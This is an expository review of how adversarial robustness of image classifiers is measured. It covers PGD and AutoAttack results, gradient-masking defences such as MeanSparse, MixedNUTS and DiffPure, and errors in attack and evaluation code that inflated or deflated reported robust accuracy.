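Many papers report robust accuracy under plain PGD, where the user chooses the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. Croce and Hein compared three step sizes on the same models for each of three losses, with 100 steps and 5 restarts. Their cross-entropy results for three CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 show how differently step size can affect the measured robust accuracy. The first model is the 2018 one by Madry and colleagues, which became a standard test case. The second was trained with a faster form of adversarial training, and the third with a defence called feature scattering.

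| Model | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | APGD, same loss | Current AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry et al., 2018 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% | 44.04% |
| Free adversarial training, 2019 | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% | 41.47% |
| Feature scattering, 2019 | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% | 36.64% |

The best step size differs for each model. For the model trained with the faster method, a poor choice adds 4.4 points to the robustness score, more than the improvement many papers claim over earlier defences. For feature scattering, the largest step beats even APGD. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient closely stops working, and PGD with very large steps becomes a kind of guided random search. With this loss, no step size comes within 20 points of AutoAttack's result for the feature-scattering model, so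 tuning the step size alone would not have revealed the full problem.

Across the L-infinity and L2 tests with the cross-entropy loss, APGD gave the lowest accuracy in 36 of 49 cases. It is a better default than any fixed step size, but a lucky choice of fixed step size can beat it.

PGD with few steps remains common. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST and attacked them with 20 steps of size ε/4 and three restarts. Durgule justifies the 20 steps by noting that the loss had stopped rising before the end. A plateau in the loss is weak evidence that the attack has found the existing errors, because plain PGD also levelled off in Croce and Hein's 1,000-step runs while APGD continued to a higher loss.

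Durgule's own results are another reason for caution about loss curves. Adversarially trained models with substantially different robust accuracies looked similar in average loss and in the stability of the gradient's direction. The number of steps before the model's first wrong answer separated them better. A normal-looking loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a robust accuracy is right, though Durgule tested two-layer convolutional networks and larger models may behave differently.

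Durgule recorded these curves only for images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. A score computed that way would be a percentage of those images, while robust accuracy is a percentage of all test images. The TRADES model classifies 53.08% of all test images correctly under AutoAttack, which is 62.5% of the images it classifies correctly without an attack. Comparing the 62.5% with a leaderboard score would suggest an error of more than nine points where none exists.

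### Reported scores under a stronger attack

Readers can use Croce and Hein's results to trace three well-known models from their originally published scores to their current AutoAttack scores. Carmon and colleagues trained their model with additional unlabelled images. The PGD row uses a step size of ε/4, 100 steps and 5 restarts.

| Evaluation | Madry et al. | Carmon et al. | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
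| Reported in the original paper | 47.04% | 62.5% | 56.43% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 44.83% | 61.86% | 55.24% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.56% | 61.47% | 55.08% |
| AutoAttack before August 2020 | 44.29% | 59.65% | 53.18% |
| Current AutoAttack | 44.04% | 59.53% | 53.08% |

The total gaps are similar, at 3.00, 2.97 and 3.35 points, but their causes differ. Croce and Hein's own PGD run removes 2.2 of the 3 points for the Madry model. For the other two models, even PGD with 500 total steps per image overstates robust accuracy by more than two points, and only the other losses and attacks in AutoAttack find the remaining errors.

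From the second row down, each column refers to the same weights and the full test set, so only the attack changes. The first row may also differ in other ways, because Croce and Hein warn that a reported score may come from a subset of the test images or from other weights. For example, if the 62.5% for Carmon and colleagues' model came from 1,000 random images, its standard error would be about 1.5 points, and sampling error alone could explain the 0.64-point drop to the PGD result. Croce and Hein used each paper's perturbation limit, so the limit does not contribute to any of these gaps.

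Some independent evidence suggests that stronger attacks would barely lower the scores of two of these models. The TRADES and Madry teams invited others to attack their checkpoints and published the best results. The lowest robust accuracies that Croce and Hein cite from these contests are 53.07% for TRADES and 44.03% for the Madry model, each lower than the current AutoAttack result by one image.

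The gap is much larger for MART, a 2020 method that gives special treatment to misclassified training images. Its paper reported 65.04%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 56.29%, a difference of 875 images on the full test set. By comparison, Gowal and colleagues used strong attacks, including MultiTargeted, on four CIFAR-10 models under L-infinity in 2020, and their reported scores were within six images of AutoAttack's. Testing on a subset of 1,000 images could not plausibly explain MART's 8.75-point gap, which would be nearly six standard errors. A weaker attack could explain it, and different weights might have contributed. The reported score would put MART 15th on the current RobustBench table instead of 54th.

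## Models whose score depends on the attack

In all but five rows of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity table, the best known robust accuracy is within 13 images of the AutoAttack score. In the other five rows, other attacks have lowered the score by 37 to 1,110 images, so a correct re-run of AutoAttack on one of those checkpoints will give a higher accuracy than the best known figure.

| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | Drop, images | Rank by AutoAttack | Rank by best known |
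|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 218 | 1 | 2 |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 314 | 3 | 7 |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 708 | 5 | 16 |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | 37 | 8 | 6 |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 1,110 | 94 | 94 |

MixedNUTS moves up two places although its own score falls, because two entries above it fall much further.

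### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are zero, undefined or misleading even though adversarial examples exist within the perturbation limit. Suppose the loss rises like a staircase as one colour value increases. The slope is zero on every step, so the attack has no direction to follow, yet the model's answer may be wrong a few steps up. The very large logits that defeat the cross-entropy loss are a numerical form of the same problem. In the five models above, the architecture causes the masking.

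The usual remedy for a layer with useless gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes. The attack computes the model's output with the real layer h, but uses the derivative of a smooth approximation g when it works backwards from the loss to the image. For the staircase, g could be the straight line through the steps. The attack then tests the altered image on the real model, so any error it finds is genuine even if the approximation is crude.

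A poor choice of g can still make the attack miss errors. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues ran the same 50-step APGD with different choices of g. Against a defence that converts each colour value to a coarse code, the identity function g(x) = x left a robust accuracy of 18.5%, and a small trained network left 3.7%. Against a defence based on JPEG compression, the identity gave the stronger attack, leaving 9.6% compared with 14.9% for the network. Reproducing a BPDA result exactly therefore requires knowing g.

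### Replacing the gradient: MeanSparse and MixedNUTS

MeanSparse adds an operator in front of the activation functions of a network that has already had adversarial training. For each channel of the network, one pass over the training set gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values a that reach the operator. Its output is

μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

The constant α sets the width of the band in which the operator erases small variations. With α = 0.25, the band would contain about a fifth of the values if they followed a normal distribution. The output is constant inside the band, so the gradient there is zero.

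*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) argues that the erased variations carry little information about the image but are useful to an attacker. It acknowledges that the operator masks gradients and reports two tests on a small ResNet-18 to check whether the gain in robustness was real.

One test used Square Attack, which needs no gradients. With α = 0.20, the operator raised robust accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. This is weak evidence, because Square Attack missed many errors in the original network, whose robust accuracy fell to 49.12% under APGD. The gain may disappear under a stronger attack.

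The other test was an adaptive attack, in which Amini's team added a penalty to PGD to discourage changes the operator would erase. With α = 0.35, this lowered robust accuracy from 55.50% to 55.26%, still above the original network's 51.56% under PGD. But APGD, a standard attack, had already reduced the modified network's accuracy to 51.36%, almost four points lower than the adaptive attack did. The adaptive attack also left the operator's zero gradients in place.

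The attack that lowered the leaderboard scores replaced those gradients. According to RobustBench's notes, the best known figures come from both versions of APGD combined with BPDA. The notes do not specify g, the function BPDA differentiates in place of the operator, but the identity is a natural choice because the operator never moves a value by more than ασ.

| Network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
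|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

An apparent gain of 157 images on the larger network became a deficit of 61, and an apparent gain of 101 on the smaller network became a deficit of 213. These results remove the evidence that the operator helps, but they do not prove that it weakens a network, because all the figures are upper bounds.

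MixedNUTS has a similar masking problem, but its developers dealt with it before submission. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine an accurate network that has no defence with a robust one, and compute each class's score from the two networks' probabilities:

score = log( (1 − w) × p_accurate + w × p_robust )

For CIFAR-10, w is 0.999. The accurate network's probabilities are set to 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest, so it determines the answer only when the robust network's lead over that class is below (1 − w)/w, or about 0.001. Before mixing, a nonlinear function stretches the robust network's scores so that its lead is usually large when it is right and small when it is wrong.

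Probabilities fixed at 0 and 1 do not respond to small changes in the image, so the accurate network contributes no gradient. The nonlinear function also has flat regions. Bai and colleagues built a smooth stand-in from the accurate network's ordinary probabilities and a version of the robust network's output that mostly bypasses the nonlinear function. The code they submitted to RobustBench returns the real model's outputs but passes back the stand-in's gradients. Unmodified AutoAttack can therefore attack the model, which gives a score of 70.08%.

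Their own evaluation computed both the attack's loss and its gradients on the stand-in, then tested the altered images on the real model, which gave 69.71%. The corresponding gaps were 0.11 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.12 on ImageNet. RobustBench labels the stronger attack "Adaptive AutoAttack", but it is unrelated to the 2021 search tool of that name.

The bypass makes MixedNUTS harder to reproduce. Someone who rebuilds the model from its formula and loads the released weights gets the same clean accuracy but different gradients, so AutoAttack will probably report higher robust accuracy. When Bai and colleagues stopped bypassing the nonlinear function in a CIFAR-100 test, robust accuracy under their attack rose from 41.80% to 42.97%. Comparing class scores between two versions of the code would not reveal the difference in gradients.

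### Attacking the base model: the stable neural ODE

A neural ODE layer treats a network's internal features z as the starting point of a differential equation, dz/dt = f(z), and passes on their value after a time T. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, train f so that the features of each class lie near stable equilibrium points, where small displacements die out. In one dimension, a displacement d near such a point follows

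d(T) = d(0) × exp(−λT)

With λ = 1 and T = 5, less than 1% of it remains. In many dimensions, stability requires every eigenvalue of f's matrix of derivatives to have a negative real part. Kang's team encourages this during training by making each diagonal entry negative and larger in size than the other entries in its row combined.

The same factor multiplies the gradient as it passes back through the layer. Under the L-infinity norm, APGD uses only the gradient's sign, so uniform shrinking doesn't affect the attack until the values round to zero. But if λ differs between directions, the layer shrinks some parts of the gradient far more than others and distorts its direction. The attack may then fail even though a small change to the image could move the features to another class's equilibrium.

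The paper's results show signs of this. Kang's team added the layer to a network trained with TRADES and ran AutoAttack's components separately at 8/255.

| Attack | Original network | With neural ODE |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| Targeted APGD | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| Targeted FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| All four together | 53.69% | 57.76% |

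On the original network, Square Attack is the weakest of the four, and targeted APGD alone comes within 0.01 points of the combined result. On the neural ODE, Square Attack is the strongest, and FAB barely lowers accuracy from its clean value of 85.18%. The combined result there is more than four points below any single attack's, so each attack misses many errors that others find, and a further attack could well find more.

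Kang and colleagues also tried a transfer attack, which creates adversarial examples on one network and tests them on another. On a different CIFAR-10 model, at a large perturbation limit of 0.1, a direct PGD attack left 55.59% robust accuracy, while examples made on a plain ResNet-18 left only 34%. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that gradient masking may explain the difference.

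The leaderboard's neural ODE is built on a WideResNet-70-16 from 2021 that has 66.56% robust accuracy. AutoAttack gave 71.28% for the two together, an apparent gain of almost five points. RobustBench lowered this to 64.20% after also testing the model on images that APGD had generated against the base network. The neural ODE dropped from fifth place to 16th, five places below its base, although its clean accuracy is higher (93.73% versus 92.23%).

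Transfer attacks work well here because the two models are closely related. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and that separately trained networks can differ greatly even when they share an architecture. A failed transfer attack is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

### Restarting a random search: k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to make gradients useless. Their activation function keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and the two largest values are 0.51 and 0.50, raising the second by 0.02 switches one neuron off and another on. This changes the next layer's input, which can change which values that layer keeps. The output jumps so often that a gradient is valid only in a tiny region around the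 image.

Xiao's team argued that BPDA would fail too, because they knew of no smooth function close to theirs and expected the errors of any approximation to build up from layer to layer. This argument doesn't cover attacks that use only the model's outputs, since those attacks don't need gradients.

The original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy for the leaderboard's DenseNet-121, a score that would rank 71st today. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, or 94th place, and Square Attack alone accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, along with one run of APGD, and reached 7.40%. The model stayed in 94th place because the neighbouring entries have 29.35% and 1.35%.

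Restarts help an attack whose success varies randomly between runs. An image with a 90% chance of surviving one run has a 4% chance of surviving 30 independent ones (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If many images are like this, the single-run score of 18.50% should vary more between seeds than the scores of ordinary robust models.

The true figure may be close to zero. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the same activation function, for which Xiao's team had claimed 50.0%. A 400-step PGD attack seemed to find errors only by chance, because the loss jumped about instead of rising steadily. At each step of their final attack, Tramèr's team averaged the slope over 20,000 random perturbations of the image to smooth out the jumps. This reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%, far worse than adversarial training achieves without the new activation function. RobustBench mentions the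 result in a note but does not use it in the ranking, because it was measured on different weights.

### The 0.2-point warning

Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack because of the k-winners-take-all result. The warning appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, which is more than 20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set and more than 10 on the leaderboard's ImageNet sample. On a sample of 512 images, two are enough to trigger it, so a warning from a small test is weaker evidence of masking.

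The leaderboard flags k-winners-take-all and, it appears, the neural ODE. It does not flag either MeanSparse entry, although AutoAttack overestimated their robust accuracy by at least 2.18 and 3.14 points. The flag depends on Square Attack finding errors that the gradient attacks missed. Square Attack is normally much weaker than APGD, so if masking makes APGD only slightly worse, Square Attack will find few of the errors that APGD misses.

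MeanSparse fits this description. Amini and colleagues also added the operator to a ResNet-18 trained without adversarial training, and APGD still reduced its accuracy to 0.01% at 8/255. The gradients outside the band were evidently good enough for the attack to change the network's prediction on almost every image, but they were not good enough for it to find the last few per cent of errors in a robust network.

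The CIFAR-100 test of MixedNUTS shows the same weakness. Without bypassing the nonlinear function, the attack overestimated robust accuracy by at least 1.17 points, or 117 images. But Square Attack found only 12 errors (0.12 points) that the gradient attacks had missed, too few to trigger the warning.

A warning is a good reason to try other attacks, but if a model has an unusual layer, the absence of a warning is weak evidence that its score is reliable. Such a model needs at least one attack run with that layer's gradient replaced. If it was built on another network, it also needs a transfer attack from that network.

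### Searching for attacks automatically

Designing an attack for each defence takes expert time. Yao and colleagues built Adaptive AutoAttack to automate part of this work. It first looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack, by removing layers or replacing their gradients and testing each change with APGD. It then builds a sequence of three attacks. To choose each one, it tries 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one combination is left. The search for the next attack uses only the images on which the earlier attacks failed.

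On 10 of 24 defences, the tool's attacks gave robust accuracies 3.0 to 50.8 points below AutoAttack's. On the other 14, the results were similar and the attacks were typically twice as fast. These 14 included five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, and none of their scores changed by more than eight images. For one of these models, the attack took 226 minutes to run, compared with 818 for AutoAttack, but finding it took another 761 minutes, for a total of 987.

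The result also depends on how much computation the search may use. For an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all model at 4/255, AutoAttack gave 64.91% and the tool's default search gave 63.56%. Allowing up to 30 seconds per image for each attack lowered the score to 17.70%, but the attack took 38 hours. The first two results were within 1.4 points of each other, but both were more than 45 points too high.

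Yao and colleagues' tool can only combine techniques that someone has already programmed into it. They expect people to keep inventing new ones and do not claim to have replaced experts.

### One standard test or an attack for each defence

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed test with nothing to tune, because researchers were evaluating their own defences badly. Guidelines for careful evaluation already existed, but even papers that tried to follow them overestimated robustness. They describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

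Tramèr and colleagues argue for attacks designed for each defence. They examined 13 defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below the claimed figure, although developers had already run adaptive evaluations on almost all of them. No single strategy worked on all 13, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A fixed test is also weak because developers can, deliberately or not, design defences that resist its particular attacks.

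The same 13 cases also show the limits of adaptive evaluation, since the developers' own adaptive attacks had failed. The same thing happened with MeanSparse four years later. An adaptive attack depends on the skill of the person who designs it, and developers have little incentive to break their own model. Outside attackers have more incentive but may never test the model. Croce and colleagues cite RobustML, an earlier site that relied entirely on community evaluations and received too few to stay up to date.

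Croce and colleagues say the two approaches are complementary. The standard test covers every entry, and the maintainers run extra attacks themselves when AutoAttack raises its warning. Croce and colleagues also say they will replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning is consistently stronger with similar compute.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the automated search and the developers' own strong attacks changed CIFAR-10 scores by a few images, so a fixed test is enough for most purposes. The large corrections were to models with an added component that interferes with gradients, so an adaptive attack is essential for those models.

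Ranking by the best known figure can favor models that have received less scrutiny. An entry that nobody has attacked separately keeps its AutoAttack score, while MixedNUTS ranks by a lower figure because its developers published a stronger attack. The best known figures are also harder to reproduce. Anyone can reproduce AutoAttack's 75.28% for MeanSparse with one command, but reproducing the 73.10% also requires the substitute gradient and the attack's settings.

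## Errors in attack and evaluation code

A programming error that weakens an attack makes a model look more robust than it is, while one that lets the attack exceed the perturbation limit makes it look less robust. Known errors have shifted robust accuracy by from a fraction of a point to about 90 points. Rerunning the faulty code repeats the wrong figure, so researchers found most of these errors by trying a second attack or reading the code.

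### The same attack from different libraries

Many evaluators take their attacks from software libraries, whose developers have often rewritten the original code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attacks' own authors, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but its breakdown (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet) adds up to 650.

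The benchmark wraps each model in code that counts forward passes, which compute the class scores, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. An attack may use 2,000 passes per image in total. After that, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no more progress. The wrapper also stores the smallest change to the image that has produced a wrong answer, because some libraries return the last image the attack reached even if an earlier one was better.

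APGD and similar attacks work at one fixed perturbation limit, so the benchmark runs them at a series of limits, doubling the limit after a failure and halving it after a success, and then narrows down the smallest limit that works. Plotting robust accuracy against the limit gives a curve for each attack. Taking the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image gives a best combined curve. Each attack's score, called optimality, compares the two:

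optimality = (ρ × ε₀ − A) / (ρ × ε₀ − A_best)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the limit at which the combined attack leaves no image correct, and A and A_best are the areas under the two curves up to ε₀. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and the best curve falls in a straight line to zero at 10/255. In units of 1/255, ρ × ε₀ is 9 and A_best is 4.5. An attack that needs twice as large a change to every image still leaves 45% correct at 10/255, so A is 6.75 and optimality is 2.25/4.5, or 50%.

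APGD, the main attack in AutoAttack, had very different scores depending on who had programmed it. ART and AdvLib are two of the libraries.

| Dataset and norm | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | Original, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% | 1 or 5 starting points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | Original, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% | 1 or 5 starting points |
| ImageNet, L2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original, 36.2% | DLR or cross-entropy loss |
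| ImageNet, L-infinity | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original, 39.1% | DLR or cross-entropy loss |

The L1 norm is the sum of all changes. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the two L1 versions scored 97% and 3%.

ART scores low partly because the benchmark caps the attack at 2,000 passes. With five starting points, the attack uses up those passes at large perturbation limits and never tries smaller ones. In an ordinary evaluation at 8/255 with no cap on passes, five starts should find at least as many errors as one. Cinà and colleagues attribute the ImageNet results to the loss, but that may not be the whole explanation, because the original and AdvLib versions scored within about two points of each other on CIFAR-10 under L2.

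The paper counts five programming errors but describes only three, all of which stop the program and so cannot produce a wrong score. The original code for the BB attack crashes unless every image is misclassified at its starting point. DeepFool in Torchattacks fails when a batch contains an image whose label equals the number of classes. FMN in the Foolbox library crashes when it moves an image back into the permitted range.

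A more dangerous failure appears only in the paper's detailed results. When Torchattacks' APGD ran on batches of CIFAR-10 images, it made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended network was 5.2%, which is the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. With one image at a time, the same attack averaged about 800 forward passes and had an optimality of 98.5%. Cinà and colleagues do not explain the failure, which could come from the library or from its interaction with their wrapper.

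The scoring code may also have a fault. The formula gives an attack that changes nothing an optimality of zero, but the L2 results list 66.2% for this run. Failed attacks were evidently scored differently, so a moderate optimality means little without the success rate.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to audit an attack's code before using it. Comparing results with a leaderboard helps with this. Anyone who had run the batched Torchattacks attack on the undefended network would have measured 94.78% robust accuracy, whereas RobustBench lists zero.

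### One wrong answer from a randomised model

The "rand" version of AutoAttack had an error in how it chose which image to return. Liu, Liu and colleagues found the error while testing DiffPure and similar defences (*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, 2024). These defences add random noise, so the classifier can label the same image differently on different passes.

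Nie and colleagues had already noticed that AutoAttack's "rand" version sometimes broke fewer images than the standard version, although "rand" is meant for randomised models. Liu's team compared "rand" with a simpler attack, 20-step PGD, which averaged ten gradients at each step over the model's random choices, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The simpler attack was usually stronger, so they looked for a fault in AutoAttack's code.

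AutoAttack accepted an image as adversarial after a single misclassification. Suppose a defence misclassifies each of 20 candidate images 10% of the time. The chance of at least one misclassification is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. AutoAttack would then accept an image that the defence classifies correctly nine times out of ten, and its later attacks would skip that image. An unmodified image that the defence misclassified by chance on the first pass could also count as broken without any attack.

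This error can raise or lower a score. If the evaluator counts every accepted image as an error, robust accuracy comes out too low for a defence that answers only once. If the evaluator classifies the returned images again, robust accuracy comes out too high, because the defence gets many of them right the second time. Liu's team changed the code to classify each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. This repair lowered all the published figures, which fits the second case.

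| Defence and norm | "rand", original | "rand", repaired | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, L-infinity | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| DDPM purifier, L-infinity | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| DDIM purifier, L-infinity | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |
| DiffPure, L2 | 81.84% | 76.37% | 75.78% |
| DDPM purifier, L2 | 71.68% | 71.09% | 72.27% |
| DDIM purifier, L2 | 77.15% | 70.70% | 71.68% |

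Liu and colleagues used two other diffusion models, DDPM and DDIM, in the same way as DiffPure's. Repairing the attack lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 to 10.9 points and brought the result within two points of PGD's in five of the six tests. The repaired attack took nearly 25 hours on the DDPM purifier, about five times as long as PGD, so they used PGD for most of their other experiments.

Re-running the leaderboard's evaluations would not have caught this error, because RobustBench does not admit randomised models. For a deterministic model, one misclassification is enough to prove that an image is adversarial, so the error gives no reason to doubt the leaderboard's scores. Re-running the "rand" version on DiffPure would have produced about the same inflated figure.

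### Wrong gradients in purification defences

A gradient attack on DiffPure has to trace each pixel's effect through dozens of cleaning steps, and storing every intermediate calculation would take too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) cautioned that this method depends on the numerical solver's performance. Checkpointing instead saves only the partly cleaned images and recomputes each step when the gradient calculation reaches it. *ADBM* (2024) judged the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and combined checkpointing with more averaging and more attack steps.

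With exact gradients, the PGD attack by Liu and colleagues reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy at 8/255 from a reported 70.64% to 55.96%. A longer version, with 200 steps and 20 gradients per step, reduced it to 48.93%. The robust accuracy of GDMP, another purification defence, fell from 90.10% to 40.97%.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found faults in the earlier checkpointing code as well. They list five problems:

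- **Too few gradients.** Standard attack software cleaned the random copies of an image one at a time, which was so slow that evaluators averaged only a few. Kassis's team processed them in parallel and used up to 128 on CIFAR-10.
- **Mismatched times.** A widely used library for solving these equations rounds the time of each step. If the checkpointing code does not do the same, the recomputed step differs slightly from the original.
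- **Different noise.** The recomputed steps may use new random numbers. This has little effect on plain DiffPure, where the noise cancels out of the gradient, but it can mislead attacks on guided defences, which steer the cleaning by the input image.
- **Missing guidance.** In a guided defence, the input also affects the answer through the guidance, and earlier code left this route out of the gradient. Some recent defences start from pure noise and use the input only as guidance, so for them the omitted route was the only one.
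- **A faulty approximation.** The code for Wang, Fu and colleagues' *DiffHammer* (2024), a specialised attack on purification defences, incorrectly implemented a published shortcut for computing gradients.

The first problem is more a shortage of computation than a coding error, but it has the same effect on the score. Kassis's team say nobody before them had included the guidance gradients, so GDMP's score of 40.97% may still be too high.

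*DiffHammer* criticises the usual way of counting errors, in which the defence cleans the final altered image once. It instead counts an attack as successful if any of several cleaned copies, typically ten, is misclassified. If each copy is independently misclassified with probability q, robust accuracy is 1 − q with one copy and (1 − q)¹⁰ with ten. With q = 0.1 for every image, these are 90% and 35%.

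With the stricter count and corrected gradients, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. This figure is not directly comparable to DiffPure's 55.96%, because much of the drop may come from the stricter count. The gradients also matter on their own, since Kassis and colleagues found AutoAttack with correct gradients significantly stronger than earlier attacks even with a single cleaned copy.

The appropriate count depends on the use. The ten-copy rule models a login system that blocks a user after ten attempts, while someone trying to get past a spam filter can keep resubmitting the same message. Taking the majority answer over several cleaned copies made the defence more robust to attacks with a norm limit, but Kassis's team left it with almost no robust accuracy by using smooth, low-frequency changes. Their attack limits how different the image looks, not how much each pixel changes, so the result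 is not comparable with a score at 8/255. *TARO* (2026) tested the same attack on CIFAR-10 and reported 0.0% robust accuracy for two standard purification defences and substantially more for the new defence it proposed.

Kassis's team found the faults by reading the code of earlier attacks. Repeating a published evaluation would not have revealed them, since the same code computes the same wrong gradients, and RobustBench has no entry to compare with. A direct test is to fix the random noise, change one pixel slightly and compare the resulting change in the loss with the change predicted from the gradient. This would expose a missing gradient path through the guidance, but it would not show that an attack averages too few gradients.

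### Perturbations that grew beyond 8/255

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a defence that needs no adversarial training. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and collects predictions from several layers of one network. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer or class can dominate. In their released code, the defence had a robust accuracy of about 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

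That November, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr published an attack that appeared to reduce robust accuracy to nearly zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how the result proved wrong. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with new code that tracked the perturbation's size, got inconsistent results, and then examined the original code.

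The attack ran in rounds and limited the changes in each to 8/255, but every round after the first measured its changes from the previous round's output instead of the original test image. The largest total change was 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. With the default of 20 rounds, it could reach 160/255. A log of each round's changes would not have revealed the error, which appeared only in the largest difference from the stored test image.

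The attackers acknowledged the mistake within days, in December 2024. Their corrected paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), adds results from a second group that had been testing the defence independently. They trained new models with the defence's released code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255, repeating each attack ten times because the defence is randomised.

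| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of PGD and a similar APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

In the fourth row, the attackers replaced CrossMax with a simple average, which gave more useful gradients, and then tested the altered images on the real defence. They attacked every image, including those that the defence misclassified at first, because a randomised model may classify them correctly on the next pass.

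The correction left the defence with some robustness, but far less than AutoAttack had suggested. Fort considers the remaining robustness meaningful and argues that the attackers used a weak demonstration model. Fort also attacked a stronger version, which combines all 54 layers of a larger set-up, and reports a preliminary figure of more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The 13.6% result was measured on 100 images, which gives it a standard error of 3.4 points from the choice of images. The two results are therefore not far apart, and they also come from models with different weights. Both are well below the 48% measured with AutoAttack.

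Fort also questions the threat model, because if an attack changes what people see, the model's new answer may not be an error. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two successfully attacked images with a short list of classes, and most people chose the same wrong class as the model. Two images and a restricted list are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked like the new class. The objection matters less for comparing scores, because every model on the same leaderboard is tested under the same perturbation limit.

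To avoid such errors, Zhang's team now check the saved images with a separate program. They also applied Zimmermann and colleagues' test of whether an attack is strong enough. The tester retrains a model's last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the limit, then runs the attack, which should find one every time. The defence's original evaluation succeeded on only 60% of images, so it was clearly missing errors.

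Re-running AutoAttack would not have exposed either problem. Zhang's team re-ran it and got figures consistent with those in the defence's repository, but the true robust accuracy was at least 34 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 50 points lower on CIFAR-10. The oversized perturbations came from a separate attack, which a leaderboard re-run does not use.

### Sabre and its four versions

Sabre is a defence that filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Diallo and Patras presented it at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) showed that the evaluation was wrong.

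A correct evaluation could not have produced some of the published figures. One was an accuracy of about 92.66% with a perturbation limit of 0.5. This limit lets an attacker set every colour value to 0.5, turning any picture into the same grey square, so the model can do no better than guess. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist for robustness evaluations and a screenshot of the paper, and it identified both problems.

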